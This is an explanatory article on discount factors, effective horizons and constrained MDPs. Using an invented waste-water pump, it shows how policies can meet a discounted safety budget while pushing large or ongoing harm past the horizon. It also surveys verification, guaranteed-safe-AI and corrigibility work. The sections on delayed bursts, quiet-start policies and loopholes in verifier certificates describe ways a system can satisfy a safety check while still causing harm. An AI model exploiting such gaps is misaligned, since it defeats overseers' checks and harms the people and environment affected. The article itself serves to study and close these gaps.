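# The effective horizon of a discount factor, and policies that push harm beyond it

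## Discounted cost bounds and the effective horizon

A discount factor is a number γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much a future reward or cost counts relative to one today. Economists use it to compare payments at different dates. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, it applies to the steps of a task. A cost t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t before being added to the total. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 counts as 0.99 at the next step and about 0.37 a hundred steps from now.

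The same device can limit harm. A designer assigns a number to the harm an AI system does at each step, discounts those numbers, and requires their sum to stay within a budget. This limit is easy to compute with, but harm that comes late enough adds almost nothing to the sum, so a system can meet the budget and still do a great deal of damage later. The amount and timing of this damage depend on γ, the largest harm a single step can do, and how long the system runs.

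### A pump, a filter and a budget

The usual model of a system that acts step by step is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward or cost for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

In an invented example, an AI system runs a pump that pushes waste water through a filter into a river. At each step it observes whether the filter is clear or clogged, then either runs the pump or flushes the filter. Running the pump with a clear filter does no harm, but each time the filter has a 2% chance of clogging before the next step. Running it with a clogged filter sends one unit of untreated water into the river and leaves the filter clogged. Flushing a clogged filter spills half a unit and clears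 it. The per-step cost, c_t, is the amount spilled at step t, counting from t = 0. Its maximum, the cap C, is 1.

A policy is a rule that gives the system's action in each situation, such as "flush whenever the filter clogs" or "never flush". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a wider definition, in which a policy maps the whole history of actions and observations to a probability for each action. This definition includes rules under which a system with a clock or a memory behaves one way for a thousand steps and another way afterwards.

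The discounted cost bound is the requirement

E[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + γ³c_3 + …] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over all chance events and d is the budget. The sum starts at step 0, and every later cost carries the weight it has from there.

For the pump, let γ = 0.99, and let u and v be the expected discounted costs starting from a clear filter and a clogged one. Under "flush whenever the filter clogs", the first step from a clear filter has zero cost, so u = 0.99 × (0.98u + 0.02v), while v = 0.5 + 0.99u. Solving these gives u ≈ 0.97. Under "never flush", a clogged filter has a cost of 1 at every step, so v = 100 and u ≈ 66. A budget of d = 1 allows the first policy and rules out the second, as it should.

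An MDP with a limit of this sort is a constrained MDP. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023), following Altman (1999), sets out the version with a fixed number of steps, where the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays below a threshold. Harm that a policy permits in one state leaves less allowed in others, so the ordinary method of solving an MDP, working backwards from the last step, may no longer find the best policy, though linear programming still does. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the version with a discounted sum of costs as standard.

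### How far the sum reaches

Suppose the cost is 1 at every step. The discounted sum is then just the total of the weights:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying S = 1 + γ + γ² + … by γ removes the first term and leaves the rest unchanged, so S − γS = 1, and the effective horizon is S = 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that the agent takes approximately 100 future steps into account.

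A discount factor of 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps because its weights sum to 100, the same total as 100 steps at full weight. The term is useful but slightly misleading, because steps after the 100th still count. The weights start to fall immediately, so the first 100 steps contribute only about 63 of the 100 units, and later steps contribute the other 37.

To find out where the weight actually runs low, split the series at step n. The terms from step n onwards are γ^n + γ^(n+1) + …, which is γ^n times the original series, or γ^n/(1−γ). As a share of the whole, that is simply γ^n. Now ask when the share has dropped to some small number ε. Setting γ^n = ε and taking logarithms gives

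n = ln(1/ε) / ln(1/γ)

The ε-horizon is the number of steps after which only a fraction ε of the total discount weight remains. Leike defines it the same way but rounds up to a whole step.

For γ near 1, ln(1/γ) is approximately 1−γ, so the ε-horizon is roughly ln(1/ε) effective horizons. After one effective horizon, the remaining share is 1/e, or about 37%. After three, it is about 5%, since ln 20 is about 3, and reaching 1% takes about 4.6. The table gives exact values for four common settings.

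| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight beyond it | Weight beyond three times it | 5% horizon (steps) | 1% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 34.9% | 4.2% | 29 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 36.6% | 4.9% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 36.8% | 5.0% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 36.8% | 5.0% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Each extra nine multiplies every horizon by about ten.

Leike proves two bounds that show why the ε-horizon matters. He works with rewards between 0 and 1 and divides the discounted sum by the total weight, so that values also lie between 0 and 1. Cutting the sum off at step m changes the value of any policy by at most the share of weight that remains, γ^m. Two policies that act identically for the first m steps also differ in value by at most γ^m, whatever they do afterwards. Both bounds carry over to capped costs. If two policies for the pump agree for the first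 459 steps, their discounted costs at γ = 0.99 differ by at most 1% of the largest possible total, even if one of them never flushes the filter again.

If the cost per step is at most C, the discounted costs from step n onwards can add up to Cγ^n/(1−γ). A designer with a small budget may care more about this amount than about the share of the total weight that remains. For γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the amount first drops below 0.05 at step 757, while the remaining share drops below 5% at step 299. Work on constrained problems tends to use the absolute amount. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets its horizon at the earliest time after which the remaining discounted cost is certain to be at most ε. It solves the problem up to that time and gets a policy that can exceed the budget by at most ε.

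*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) also truncates the calculation at the effective horizon, but it assumes that a zero-cost action is always available, so that the policy can stay within its limit afterward. The pump does not satisfy this assumption, because running and flushing both spill something when the filter is clogged. Even where a harmless action exists, the policy may not take it, and the truncated calculation would not show whether it does.

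The word "horizon" has other meanings too, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) sets γ = 1 − 2/(h+1) for a horizon length h, so that the discounted weights have the same centre of mass as h equal weights. γ = 0.99 then gives a horizon of 199 steps, about twice the effective horizon for the same discounting. When the weights are powers of γ, the horizon is the same at every step, but with other discount functions it can change. If the weight at step t is 1/t², Leike's formula gives a 5% horizon of about 19t steps, seen from step t, so the horizon lengthens as the run goes on.

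### Steps and clock time

A discount factor applies per step, so the effective horizon in clock time depends on how long a step lasts. With γ = 0.999 and one step a second, the effective horizon is 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, and 95% of the weight falls within the first 50 minutes. At ten steps a second, the effective horizon is 100 seconds. At one step a day, it is nearly three years.

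OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, had a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, according to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019). Sixteen steps took 2.1 seconds of game time, or about 0.13 seconds each, so the effective horizon of 6,300 steps was just under 14 minutes. An average game lasts 40 minutes, and between 5% and 6% of the weight, measured from the first step, fell after the 40-minute mark. The paper calls this discount factor very high, which is true for a game, but a 14-minute horizon is very short for a machine meant to run beside a river for ten years.

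The discount factor can also be calculated from a desired horizon. To keep the horizon constant in physical time while the interval between control actions varied, the detonation-engine work used γ = 1 − Δt/T_h, where Δt is the length of a step and T_h is the desired horizon. A step of 10 time units and a horizon of 100 give γ = 0.9. If engineers speed up a controller from one step a second to ten and leave γ unchanged, the bound in a safety specification effectively covers a tenth of the original period, even though the specification's text is the same. A horizon of one year at one step a second would need γ ≈ 0.99999997.

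### Why anyone discounts a safety specification

Over an endless run, a plain sum of costs usually has no limit, which makes it hard to use as a seemingly safer alternative to a discounted sum. Even under the careful policy, the pump spills half a unit about once every 51 steps. At one step a minute, that makes roughly 5,150 units in a year and twice as much in two. Both the good policy and the bad one eventually exceed any fixed budget on the undiscounted total. Leike introduces discounting to avoid such divergent sums. With a discount factor γ below 1 and a cap C on the cost per step, the discounted total can never exceed C/(1−γ). The cap is essential because costs that grow faster than γ^t shrinks would make even the discounted sum infinite.

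The second reason is the convergence of algorithms. The textbook way to evaluate a policy starts from a guess of zero for every state, then repeatedly recomputes each state's cost from the costs of the states that may follow it. After n rounds the calculation covers exactly the first n steps, and the remaining error is at most Cγ^n/(1−γ), so a programmer can work out in advance how many rounds are needed. There is no such guarantee when γ = 1. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) interprets 1−γ as the chance of stopping at each step. It therefore classes the discounted setting as finite-horizon and calls the common view that it is infinite-horizon a mistake.

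A third argument comes from verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to check whether a system behaves as specified. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003), in *Discounting the future in systems theory*, proposed that discounting belongs in systems engineering as naturally as in economics, because in a system that never terminates, a possible bug in the distant future is "less troubling than a potential bug today". They also claimed that discounting has mathematical benefits, since discounted properties can be computed to any desired precision and change only slightly when the system changes slightly.

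A small change in a model can greatly change an undiscounted probability of harm. Suppose one filter never clogs and another clogs with probability 1 in 10,000 per step. Nobody could tell them apart in an afternoon's testing, yet given unlimited time, the probability of ever clogging is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If a clog at step t counts as 0.99^t, the two values are 0 and about 0.01. Since every model of a real system is slightly wrong, an analyst has good reason to prefer the discounted measure, which differs only slightly between the two filters.

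The claim about distant bugs is more open to doubt. It is plausible for faults that strike at random in a system that engineers inspect and repair, because they have time to find a late bug, and someone may replace the system before the bug appears. The claim is much weaker for harm that nobody can undo. It is weaker still when the timing of the harm depends on the policy. A spill in year nine damages a river as much as one in year one, but an optimiser that is penalised for early harm and hardly at all for late harm can reduce its penalty by delaying the spill.

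Discounted temporal logic expresses the view of the 2003 paper numerically. Temporal logic is a language for statements about how a system behaves over time, such as "every request eventually gets a response" or "the pump never spills". In its ordinary form, each statement is either true or false. In the same year, de Alfaro (2003) presented discounting as one of two ways to make such verdicts quantitative, the other being the probability that a statement holds. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, applied discounting to linear temporal logic, the variant that describes single runs. A statement receives a value between 0 and 1, and the longer a run takes to fulfil an "eventually", the lower the value. The value of "never spill" is 1 minus the weight of the first spill, so with weights 0.99^t a spill at step 0 gives 0, a first spill at step 100 gives 0.63 and one at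 step 500 gives 0.993. A system's value is that of its worst run. The main difference from a discounted cost is that the values do not accumulate, so a single spill at step 500 and a spill at every step from 500 onwards both score 0.993. Almagor and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a system's value reaches a given threshold, and that with exponential discounting the problem is no harder, in complexity class, than checking ordinary linear temporal logic. The proof uses the horizon, because either the value falls below the threshold within a bounded number of steps, or it never does and an ordinary true-or-false operator can replace the discounted one. For "never spill" and a threshold of 0.99, the bounded part is the first 459 steps, the 1% horizon from the table. Their logic also keeps the undiscounted operators, so a designer can still specify that a spill must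 never happen, however late. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) extends the approach to several agents who compete or cooperate.

### The bound inside guaranteed safe AI

A discounted cost bound is only one part of an argument that a system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that aim for quantitative guarantees and share three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the pump example, the MDP with its 2% chance of clogging is the world model, the inequality with γ = 0.99 and d = 1 is the safety specification, and the calculation that gave 0.97 serves as the verifier. The guarantee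 can be a proof of perfect behaviour, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation.

They argue against relying on tests alone partly because inputs drift over a long horizon. A car that drives a million miles without intervention supports a claim about the next million only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers may, for instance, grow more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. They expect powerful AI to speed up the drift by creating unprecedented situations, and they conclude that strong guarantees need an explicit model of the future.

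Under the framework's definition, the world model should cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to the safety specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of including too many. The framework leaves the form of the specification open, but a discounted bound fits poorly with this requirement. A world model may correctly predict that the pump will foul the river at step 5,000. With γ = 0.99, that harm has a weight of about 1.5 × 10^−22 in the sum, so the prediction has no influence on the verdict, even though the modellers have fully met the requirement and the verifier's certificate is valid. If "relevant" means "able to change whether the bound holds", a modeller could even leave the event out. The requirement protects against a short-sighted world model, but not against a specification with the same defect.

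Without the discount, the verifier would have to establish safety with no time limit, which is impossible for AI systems in general. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the requirement to stay corrigible, that is, open to correction and shutdown by people. The proof builds an agent that runs an arbitrary computer program and takes one catastrophic action if the program halts. A verifier that could classify every such agent could also decide which programs halt, which Turing showed to be impossible. Nayebi extends the result to verifiers that use the records of current oversight schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge.

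The theorem covers arbitrary programs, but it does not hold for some restricted classes. The pump, for example, has two states and known probabilities, so a few lines of algebra are enough to work out its behaviour at all future times. Nayebi is concerned with agents that adversaries have modified, which lack this simple structure.

Nayebi shows that a randomised procedure can check safety efficiently over a fixed horizon of H steps, provided H grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. He calls such horizons a "decidable island". The procedure runs the agent in simulation many times for H steps, adds noise to protect private data, averages the results and reports "safe" if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. The formal definition of safety, however, requires a violation probability of exactly zero. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten has a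 true violation rate below this threshold, so a pass is statistical evidence against frequent failure within H steps, but it does not prove that failure cannot happen.

Discounting lets a finite simulation approximately check a specification with an unbounded time horizon. For γ = 0.99 and a per-step cost cap of 1, simulating the first 757 steps determines the discounted cost to within 0.05, apart from sampling error, whatever the system does afterward. This is a real practical advantage, but the check leaves out everything from step 758 on.

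Discounting also explicitly loosens Nayebi's own guarantee for agents that act over many steps. The guarantee covers an agent that comes within a fixed error of maximising a discounted sum in which safety terms outweigh the task. The bound on the probability that this agent fails at step t is proportional to that error divided by γ^t. A failure at step t lowers the discounted sum by only γ^t times what it would at the start, so the same overall error allows more frequent failures later. At γ = 0.99, the bound is a hundred times looser at step 459 than at step 0.

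## One large harm, delayed until the bound allows it

The simplest policy that exploits a discounted cost bound causes no harm for a long time and then a great deal at once. Suppose the system that runs the pump can also send untreated waste into an old storage tank beside the river. The tank holds for T steps and then bursts, releasing L units in a single step. This harm is possible only if the per-step cap C is at least L; under a lower cap, the policy would have to spread the harm over many steps.

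### A corridor with a burst at the end

In the MDP, the tank is a corridor of T harmless states. The system enters it at step 0, moves one state along at each step whatever it does, and reaches the end at step T, when the tank bursts at a cost of L. Nothing harmful happens afterwards. The discounted sum therefore has a single non-zero term, γ^T L, and the policy complies exactly when

L ≤ d/γ^T

The right-hand side is the largest harm the bound allows after a delay of T steps. It equals d with no delay, and each step of delay multiplies it by 1/γ, so it doubles every ln 2/ln(1/γ) steps, or about every 69 steps at γ = 0.99.

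*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) derives a budget of d = 10 from a limit on how often a learning system may act dangerously. A dangerous action costs 1, any other action costs 0, and at most one action in ten may be dangerous. At that limit the average cost is 0.1 per step, and a constant cost of 0.1 has a discounted sum of 0.1/(1−0.99) = 10. The conversion assumes that dangerous actions occur at an even rate. The tank's harm all comes in one step, so a budget of 10 no longer corresponds to a rate of one in ten.

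Solving the condition for T gives the delay that a harm of size L needs:

T ≥ ln(L/d) / ln(1/γ)

This delay is the ε-horizon with ε = d/L. For a harm of 1,000, d/L is 1%, so the delays are the 1% horizons from the earlier table. The table below also gives the delays for larger and smaller harms, in whole steps.

| Harm L, with d = 10 | Delay at γ = 0.9 | Delay at γ = 0.99 | Delay at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
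| 20 | 7 | 69 | 693 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 459 | 4,603 |
| 1,000,000 | 110 | 1,146 | 11,508 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 175 | 1,833 | 18,412 |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the harm, but almost exactly in proportion to the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 and one step a second, the bound permits a harm of 1,000 after less than eight minutes and a harm of a billion after about half an hour. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the half-hour delay to about five hours. Cutting the budget from 10 to 1 has much less effect, adding 229 steps at γ = 0.99 whatever the size of the harm.

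The gain from a larger γ also shrinks if the designer holds the permitted rate fixed instead of the budget. At γ = 0.999, a permitted rate of one dangerous action in ten corresponds to a budget of d = 100, and a policy then has to delay a harm of 1,000 by only 2,302 steps.

A budget of exactly zero would forbid the burst after any delay, because γ^T L is never zero. In practice a verifier computes to some tolerance. If it treats anything below 0.05 as zero, the budget is effectively 0.05, and at γ = 0.99 it accepts a harm of 1,000 delayed by at least 986 steps.

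### The unspent budget as a deposit

An operator can also keep track of the bound while the system runs. Let b be the unspent budget in current units, so that one unit of harm now uses up one unit of b. It starts at d. A cost c leaves b − c, and since costs at the next step have only γ times the weight, the same remainder covers 1/γ times as much harm there:

next b = (b − c)/γ

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses this update to include the remaining budget b in the policy's input. On any single run, the discounted cost stays within d as long as b never falls below zero.

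At γ = 0.99, an unused harm budget of 10 grows by 1.01% per step, reaching 20 after 69 steps and about 1,008 after 459. The burst then uses 1,000 and leaves 8, which grows at the same rate. By step 940 the budget again exceeds 1,000, enough for a second burst of the same size. The two bursts together have a discounted harm of just under 10.

This accounting would be sound for money, but it is not for the river. *Mixed Criteria*, by Feinberg and Shwartz, explains that economists discount future sums because money invested now earns a return. If an operator put 10 into an account at this rate, and money could make up for the damage, the account would pay for the burst in full at step 459. The river has no such account. The formula adds interest, but a year without a spill does not make the river better able to withstand one.

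### Waiting compared with a lottery

Whether an optimiser would delay a harmful act depends on what it gains from the act and when the gain arrives. In the first case, the gain and the harm arrive together. At each step the system can wait or act. It can act only once, and doing so brings a reward of 100 and a harm of 1,000. The harm budget is 10, and both reward and harm have a discount factor of 0.99.

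The system could use a lottery at step 0, acting with probability d/L, or 1%, and otherwise never acting. Its expected harm is 10 and its expected reward is 1. Or it could wait 459 steps and then act for certain, for a discounted harm of 9.92 and a discounted reward of 0.99. No timing within the budget gives a higher expected reward than the lottery. The reward is always a tenth of the harm, and discounting shrinks both by the same factor, so the discounted reward cannot exceed a tenth of the budget. Waiting gives slightly less only because the delay has to be a whole number of steps.

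The lottery releases 10 units into the river on average, while the delayed act releases 1,000 for certain. The optimiser scores the two policies almost equally, so which one it selects can depend on incidental features of the algorithm.

A third policy has the same score and looks the most harmless. At each step until it acts, the system acts with a fixed probability of about 1 in 10,000. The policy's expected discounted cost is 10 and its expected discounted reward is 1, the same as for the lottery. But over an endless run the system is certain to act eventually, on average after about 9,900 steps. Standard theory favours policies of this type, with fixed probabilities in each state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if any policy satisfies a set of M discounted constraints, an optimal policy of this type exists and needs at most M more actions than a policy without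 randomness. It also proves that there is an equally good policy that may depend on the time up to some step and then follows a fixed, non-random rule. Neither result guarantees that the undiscounted harm is small.

In general, a harm L that comes at step t with probability p uses pγ^t L of the budget, so low probability and long delay are interchangeable under the bound. If 1−γ were a real chance of stopping at each step, as in the earlier interpretation, a system that waited 459 steps would last long enough to act in only 0.99% of runs. For a pump that keeps running, γ^T only reduces the burst's weight in the sum, and the burst still happens with probability 1.

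Low probability loosens a constraint even when there is no discounting. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) examines what an overall limit on a long-run average implies once a system has reached a particular state. In an example taken from Haviv, the system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. Half of all runs enter a region where the share is 20%, so the other half may spend only 5%. The limit can also loosen, and the paper warns that it may become unreasonably loose in a state the system rarely reaches. In the lottery, a run in which the system acts has an allowance of d/p = 1,000. Delay gives the delayed act almost the same allowance, even though only one course of events is possible.

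Researchers have paid a good deal of attention to the lottery. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that limits on expected cost allow optimal policies that mix rare catastrophes with overcautious behaviour the rest of the time. In their experiments they penalise only the part of a run's cost that exceeds the budget. Applied to discounted cost, this penalises the lottery, which exceeds the budget by 990 in one run out of a hundred, or 9.9 on average. It doesn't penalise the delayed act, which costs 9.92 in every run and never exceeds the budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include among the common formulations a stricter rule that requires the discounted sum to stay within the budget with probability 1. This rule forbids the lottery but allows the delay, so waiting, which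 was marginally worse than the lottery, becomes the best policy.

A ban on randomness has a similar effect. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that random choices are hard to justify in many applications, including autonomous driving, because they make it harder to explain a system's behaviour and to hold anyone accountable for it. This concern is reasonable, but a system that may not randomise can comply here only by giving up the reward or waiting for it.

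### Benefit first, harm later

The optimiser gains more from the tank than from an act that it has to postpone. The only difference is that the tank's harm comes later than its benefit. Suppose that diverting the waste saves the operator the cost of treating it, worth a reward of 100 at step 0, and that the tank bursts 459 steps later. The discounted harm is again 9.92, but the reward now counts in full, so the optimiser gets 100, a hundred times as much as from the lottery.

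The system also gains from shorter delays. If the tank lasts only 69 steps, the system can divert the waste with a probability of 2% and stay within budget, for an expected reward of 2. If it lasts 230 steps, the probability rises to about 10%. Each further 69 steps doubles the expected reward until the probability reaches 1. Beyond that point, a longer-lasting tank doesn't increase the reward from that tank, but it frees budget for more tanks. A burst at step 918 has a discounted cost of less than 0.1, so the system could fill a hundred such tanks at the start and stay within budget, even though 100,000 units would later enter the river.

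Skipped maintenance is similar, since the saving is immediate and the breakdown comes later. Discounting can even make it optimal to put off an unavoidable job forever. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, a repair costs 150 at any time, and each step without it costs 1. Repairing now costs 150, while waiting one step and then repairing costs 1 + 0.99 × 150 = 149.5. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the policy with the lowest discounted cost never makes the repair. Its discounted cost is 100, but its undiscounted total grows without limit. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which discounting keeps a planner from reaching its goal. They consider the discount factor an arbitrary parameter with little engineering meaning in most applications, and recommend minimising "truecost",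 which is measured in real resources such as time or energy. That is good advice for a system that stops once it reaches a goal, but a pump has no goal state at which its undiscounted total could stop growing.

### Separate discount factors for reward and cost

So far rewards and costs have shared one discount factor, but the standard formulation in Wachi and colleagues gives each its own. Feinberg and Shwartz argue that different quantities clearly lose value at unrelated rates, so a problem that combines several quantities naturally has several discount factors. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also allows a separate discount factor for each added constraint.

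In the earlier example, where an act brings a reward of 100 and a harm of 1,000 at the same step, the act becomes worth delaying if the reward's discount factor rises to 0.999 while the cost's stays at 0.99. A lottery at step 0 is still worth 1. Acting at step 459 still has a discounted cost of 9.92, but the reward is now worth 63.2. Each step of waiting multiplies the permitted probability of acting by 1/0.99 and the value of the reward by 0.999, for a net gain of about 0.9%. Once the probability reaches 1, further waiting only loses reward.

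If the factors are reversed, with 0.99 for reward and 0.999 for cost, every step of waiting loses value. The harm would have to be delayed by 4,603 steps, by which time the reward is worth practically nothing, so an immediate lottery is best. A designer can remove this incentive by making the cost's discount factor at least as large as the reward's. This doesn't remove the incentive in the tank example, where the reward arrives before any waiting begins. It is also easy to accidentally raise the reward's factor, so that a system learns longer tasks, without raising the cost's to match.

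The calculation is simpler when the discount factors are equal because, as Wachi and colleagues note, an algorithm can then add a multiple of the cost to the reward and work with a single value function. Methods also exist for unequal factors. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm that computes an optimal policy for one discounted cost, subject to a bound on a second cost with a different discount factor. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* gives a linear program for approximate solutions. In the example above, any method that finds the optimum must return a policy that waits, because no policy that acts at once comes close to 63.

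Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, restrict the search to policies that always take the same action in the same state. If waiting leaves the state unchanged, such a policy must act at once or never. Acting at once breaks the bound, so the restriction would prevent the delayed harm. It does not help with the corridor, where each step leads to a new state, or with any system that can read a clock.

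### Delay without deception

An optimiser can produce a policy that delays harm without intent to deceive the verifier. Given the rewards, costs, discount factors and budget, it searches for the compliant policy with the highest score. If the best policy fills a tank that bursts at step 459, the optimiser returns that policy, and the verifier correctly calculates a discounted cost of 9.92.

Chess programs did something similar decades ago, without any intent to mislead their programmers. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) described the horizon effect, in which a program misjudges a position because of where its search stops. In a later account by Tony Marsland, quoted on the Chessprogramming Wiki, programs insert delaying moves that push an inevitable loss of material past the maximum search depth, "so that the loss is hidden". For example, if a program's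 search finds that it will lose its queen just before the maximum depth, it may sacrifice a rook to postpone that loss, and end up losing both.

A chess program searches again after every move, so the loss eventually comes within its search depth, but a discounted bound measured only from step 0 is not recalculated at later steps. At step 458, the burst is one step away and its discounted cost from there is 990, yet the policy still satisfies the bound because the cost discounted to step 0 is 9.92. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) identifies this weakness, noting that "low early costs may offset high future costs", and instead limits the discounted cost from every point the policy can reach. A limit of 10 at each of those points would rule out the tank.

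## A quiet start followed by harm at every step

A low cap on per-step cost rules out the tank's burst, and such caps are common. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) restricts every per-step cost to a range from 0 to a fixed maximum. In its navigation tasks, a step costs 1 if a simulated robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. Even with a cap of 1, a bound on discounted cost allows a system to do one unit of harm at every step forever if the harm starts late enough.

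### The delay that the bound requires

Consider a policy that costs nothing before step T and the full cap C at step T and every step after it. Its discounted cost is

γ^T C + γ^(T+1) C + γ^(T+2) C + … = γ^T C/(1−γ)

The policy complies when this is at most d. Solving for T gives

T ≥ ln(C/(d(1−γ))) / ln(1/γ)

If C/(1−γ) is no larger than d, the system can do the maximum harm from the first step. Otherwise the delay is the ε-horizon with ε = d(1−γ)/C. This ε is the budget d as a share of the largest possible discounted total, C/(1−γ). With C = 1, γ = 0.99 and d = 10, the largest total is 100 and the share is 10%. Maximum harm at every step from step 229 gives a discounted total of 10.01, slightly over the budget. Starting at step 230 gives 9.91, which is within it.

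The per-step cap slows the damage. Without it, a burst of a million units complies after 1,146 steps, whereas a system limited to one unit per step needs at least a million steps to do the same harm. But unlike a single burst, the capped harm continues, so its undiscounted total after N steps, C(N−T), grows for as long as the system runs.

The pump from the first section can behave this way even under its tighter budget of d = 1. Suppose it flushes the filter at every clog until step 769, and then never flushes again. Flushing at every clog indefinitely would have a discounted cost of about 0.971, which leaves 0.029 of the budget unused. Stopping adds about 66 to the discounted cost measured from step 769. The discount weight at that step is 0.00044, so stopping adds just under 0.029 measured from the start, and the policy's total discounted cost is slightly less than 1.

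If each step takes a minute, this pump stops flushing its filter after less than 13 hours. The filter clogs about 50 minutes later on average, and from then on the pump spills a full unit at every step. It spills roughly 525,000 units in the first year, compared with 5,150 for a pump that keeps flushing, yet both pumps satisfy the bound.

### Turning a permitted rate into a budget

Few designers start from a discounted budget. It is more natural to say how often a system may do something dangerous and then work out the budget from that, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* does. For a run of N steps in which evenly spread dangerous steps cost 1 each, its full formula is

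d = rate × (1−γ^N)/(1−γ)

When N is large, γ^N is negligible, so d = rate/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a rate of 10% gives d = 10, which is the tank's budget.

This budget also allows danger at every step from step 230 onwards. In a run of 1,000 steps, the longest episode in the paper's experiments, that makes 770 dangerous steps where the designer intended at most 100. This happens because the derivation assumes that dangerous steps are spread evenly over the run, but the resulting bound does not enforce that. Dropping γ^N has little effect, since it changes the budget by less than 0.01% at γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000.

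The same budget can be far too strict as well as far too lax. If the dangerous steps come at the beginning, it allows only ten, with a discounted cost of 9.56, because an eleventh would bring the total to 10.47. A system that takes a dangerous step with probability 10% throughout uses the budget exactly and averages 100 dangerous steps in a run of 1,000. So a budget of 10 can allow 10, 100 or 770 dangerous steps, depending on when they happen.

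With C = 1 and d = rate/(1−γ), the share ε in the formula for T equals the permitted rate. The quiet period is therefore as long as the 10% horizon at a 10% rate, and as long as the 1% horizon at a 1% rate. The table shows the results for a run of 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99.

| Permitted rate | Budget d | Steps before the harm starts | Dangerous steps in 1,000 | Dangerous steps intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
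| 10% | 10 | 230 | 770 | 100 |
| 1% | 1 | 459 | 541 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 688 | 312 | 1 |

Requiring a lower rate reduces the number of dangerous steps, but by much less than the designer would expect. At a rate of 10%, the policy takes about 8 times as many dangerous steps as intended, and at 0.1% it takes 312 times as many. The longer the run, the less the quiet period matters, and at all three rates nearly every step is eventually dangerous.

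Whether an optimiser would choose this timing again depends on the two discount factors. Suppose each dangerous step brings a reward of 1. If reward and cost share a factor of 0.99, waiting again gains nothing: taking a dangerous step with probability 10% throughout earns 10, while waiting until step 230 and then taking one at every step earns 9.91. If the reward's factor is 0.999 and the cost's stays at 0.99, the constant 10% policy earns 100 and the waiting policy earns 794. No compliant policy can do noticeably better, because later dangerous steps bring more reward per unit of budget. An exact optimiser would therefore take no dangerous steps early on and only dangerous steps after that.

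*Feasible Actor-Critic* uses 0.99 for both, and its experiments show no sign of the problem. In two simulated tasks, a robot collects bonuses in an arena while it avoids obstacles. The researchers trained the robot against the discounted budget of 10, then counted the test episodes in which more than 10% of steps were dangerous, which is an undiscounted measure. Their method exceeded that rate in 3 episodes out of 100 on one task and 8 on the other, while three comparison methods exceeded it in 47 to 77. The quiet-start policy would have failed this test every time. The conversion probably works here because the obstacles lie all over the arena, so a robot meets them throughout an episode and gains nothing by postponing a collision. Their method also applies the budget from every feasible starting state. If those include the states that a quiet-start policy reaches at step 230, where its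 discounted cost is 100, this requirement excludes that policy, which the conversion formula alone would allow.

### Discounted training and undiscounted limits

Some work on safe reinforcement learning skips the conversion because the benchmark states its limit as a plain total per episode. Lim and Yoo note that many tasks do this, and that the limit has to be on the same scale as the quantity it constrains. Their navigation tasks allow a total cost of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. Using 25 as the discounted limit would allow an even rate of 25%, ten times what the task allows. It would also allow danger at every step from step 138 on, or 862 dangerous steps in an episode. Converting the task's 2.5% rate correctly gives a discounted limit of 2.5, but this still allows danger at every step from step 368 on, which makes 632 dangerous steps instead of the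 25 the task allows.

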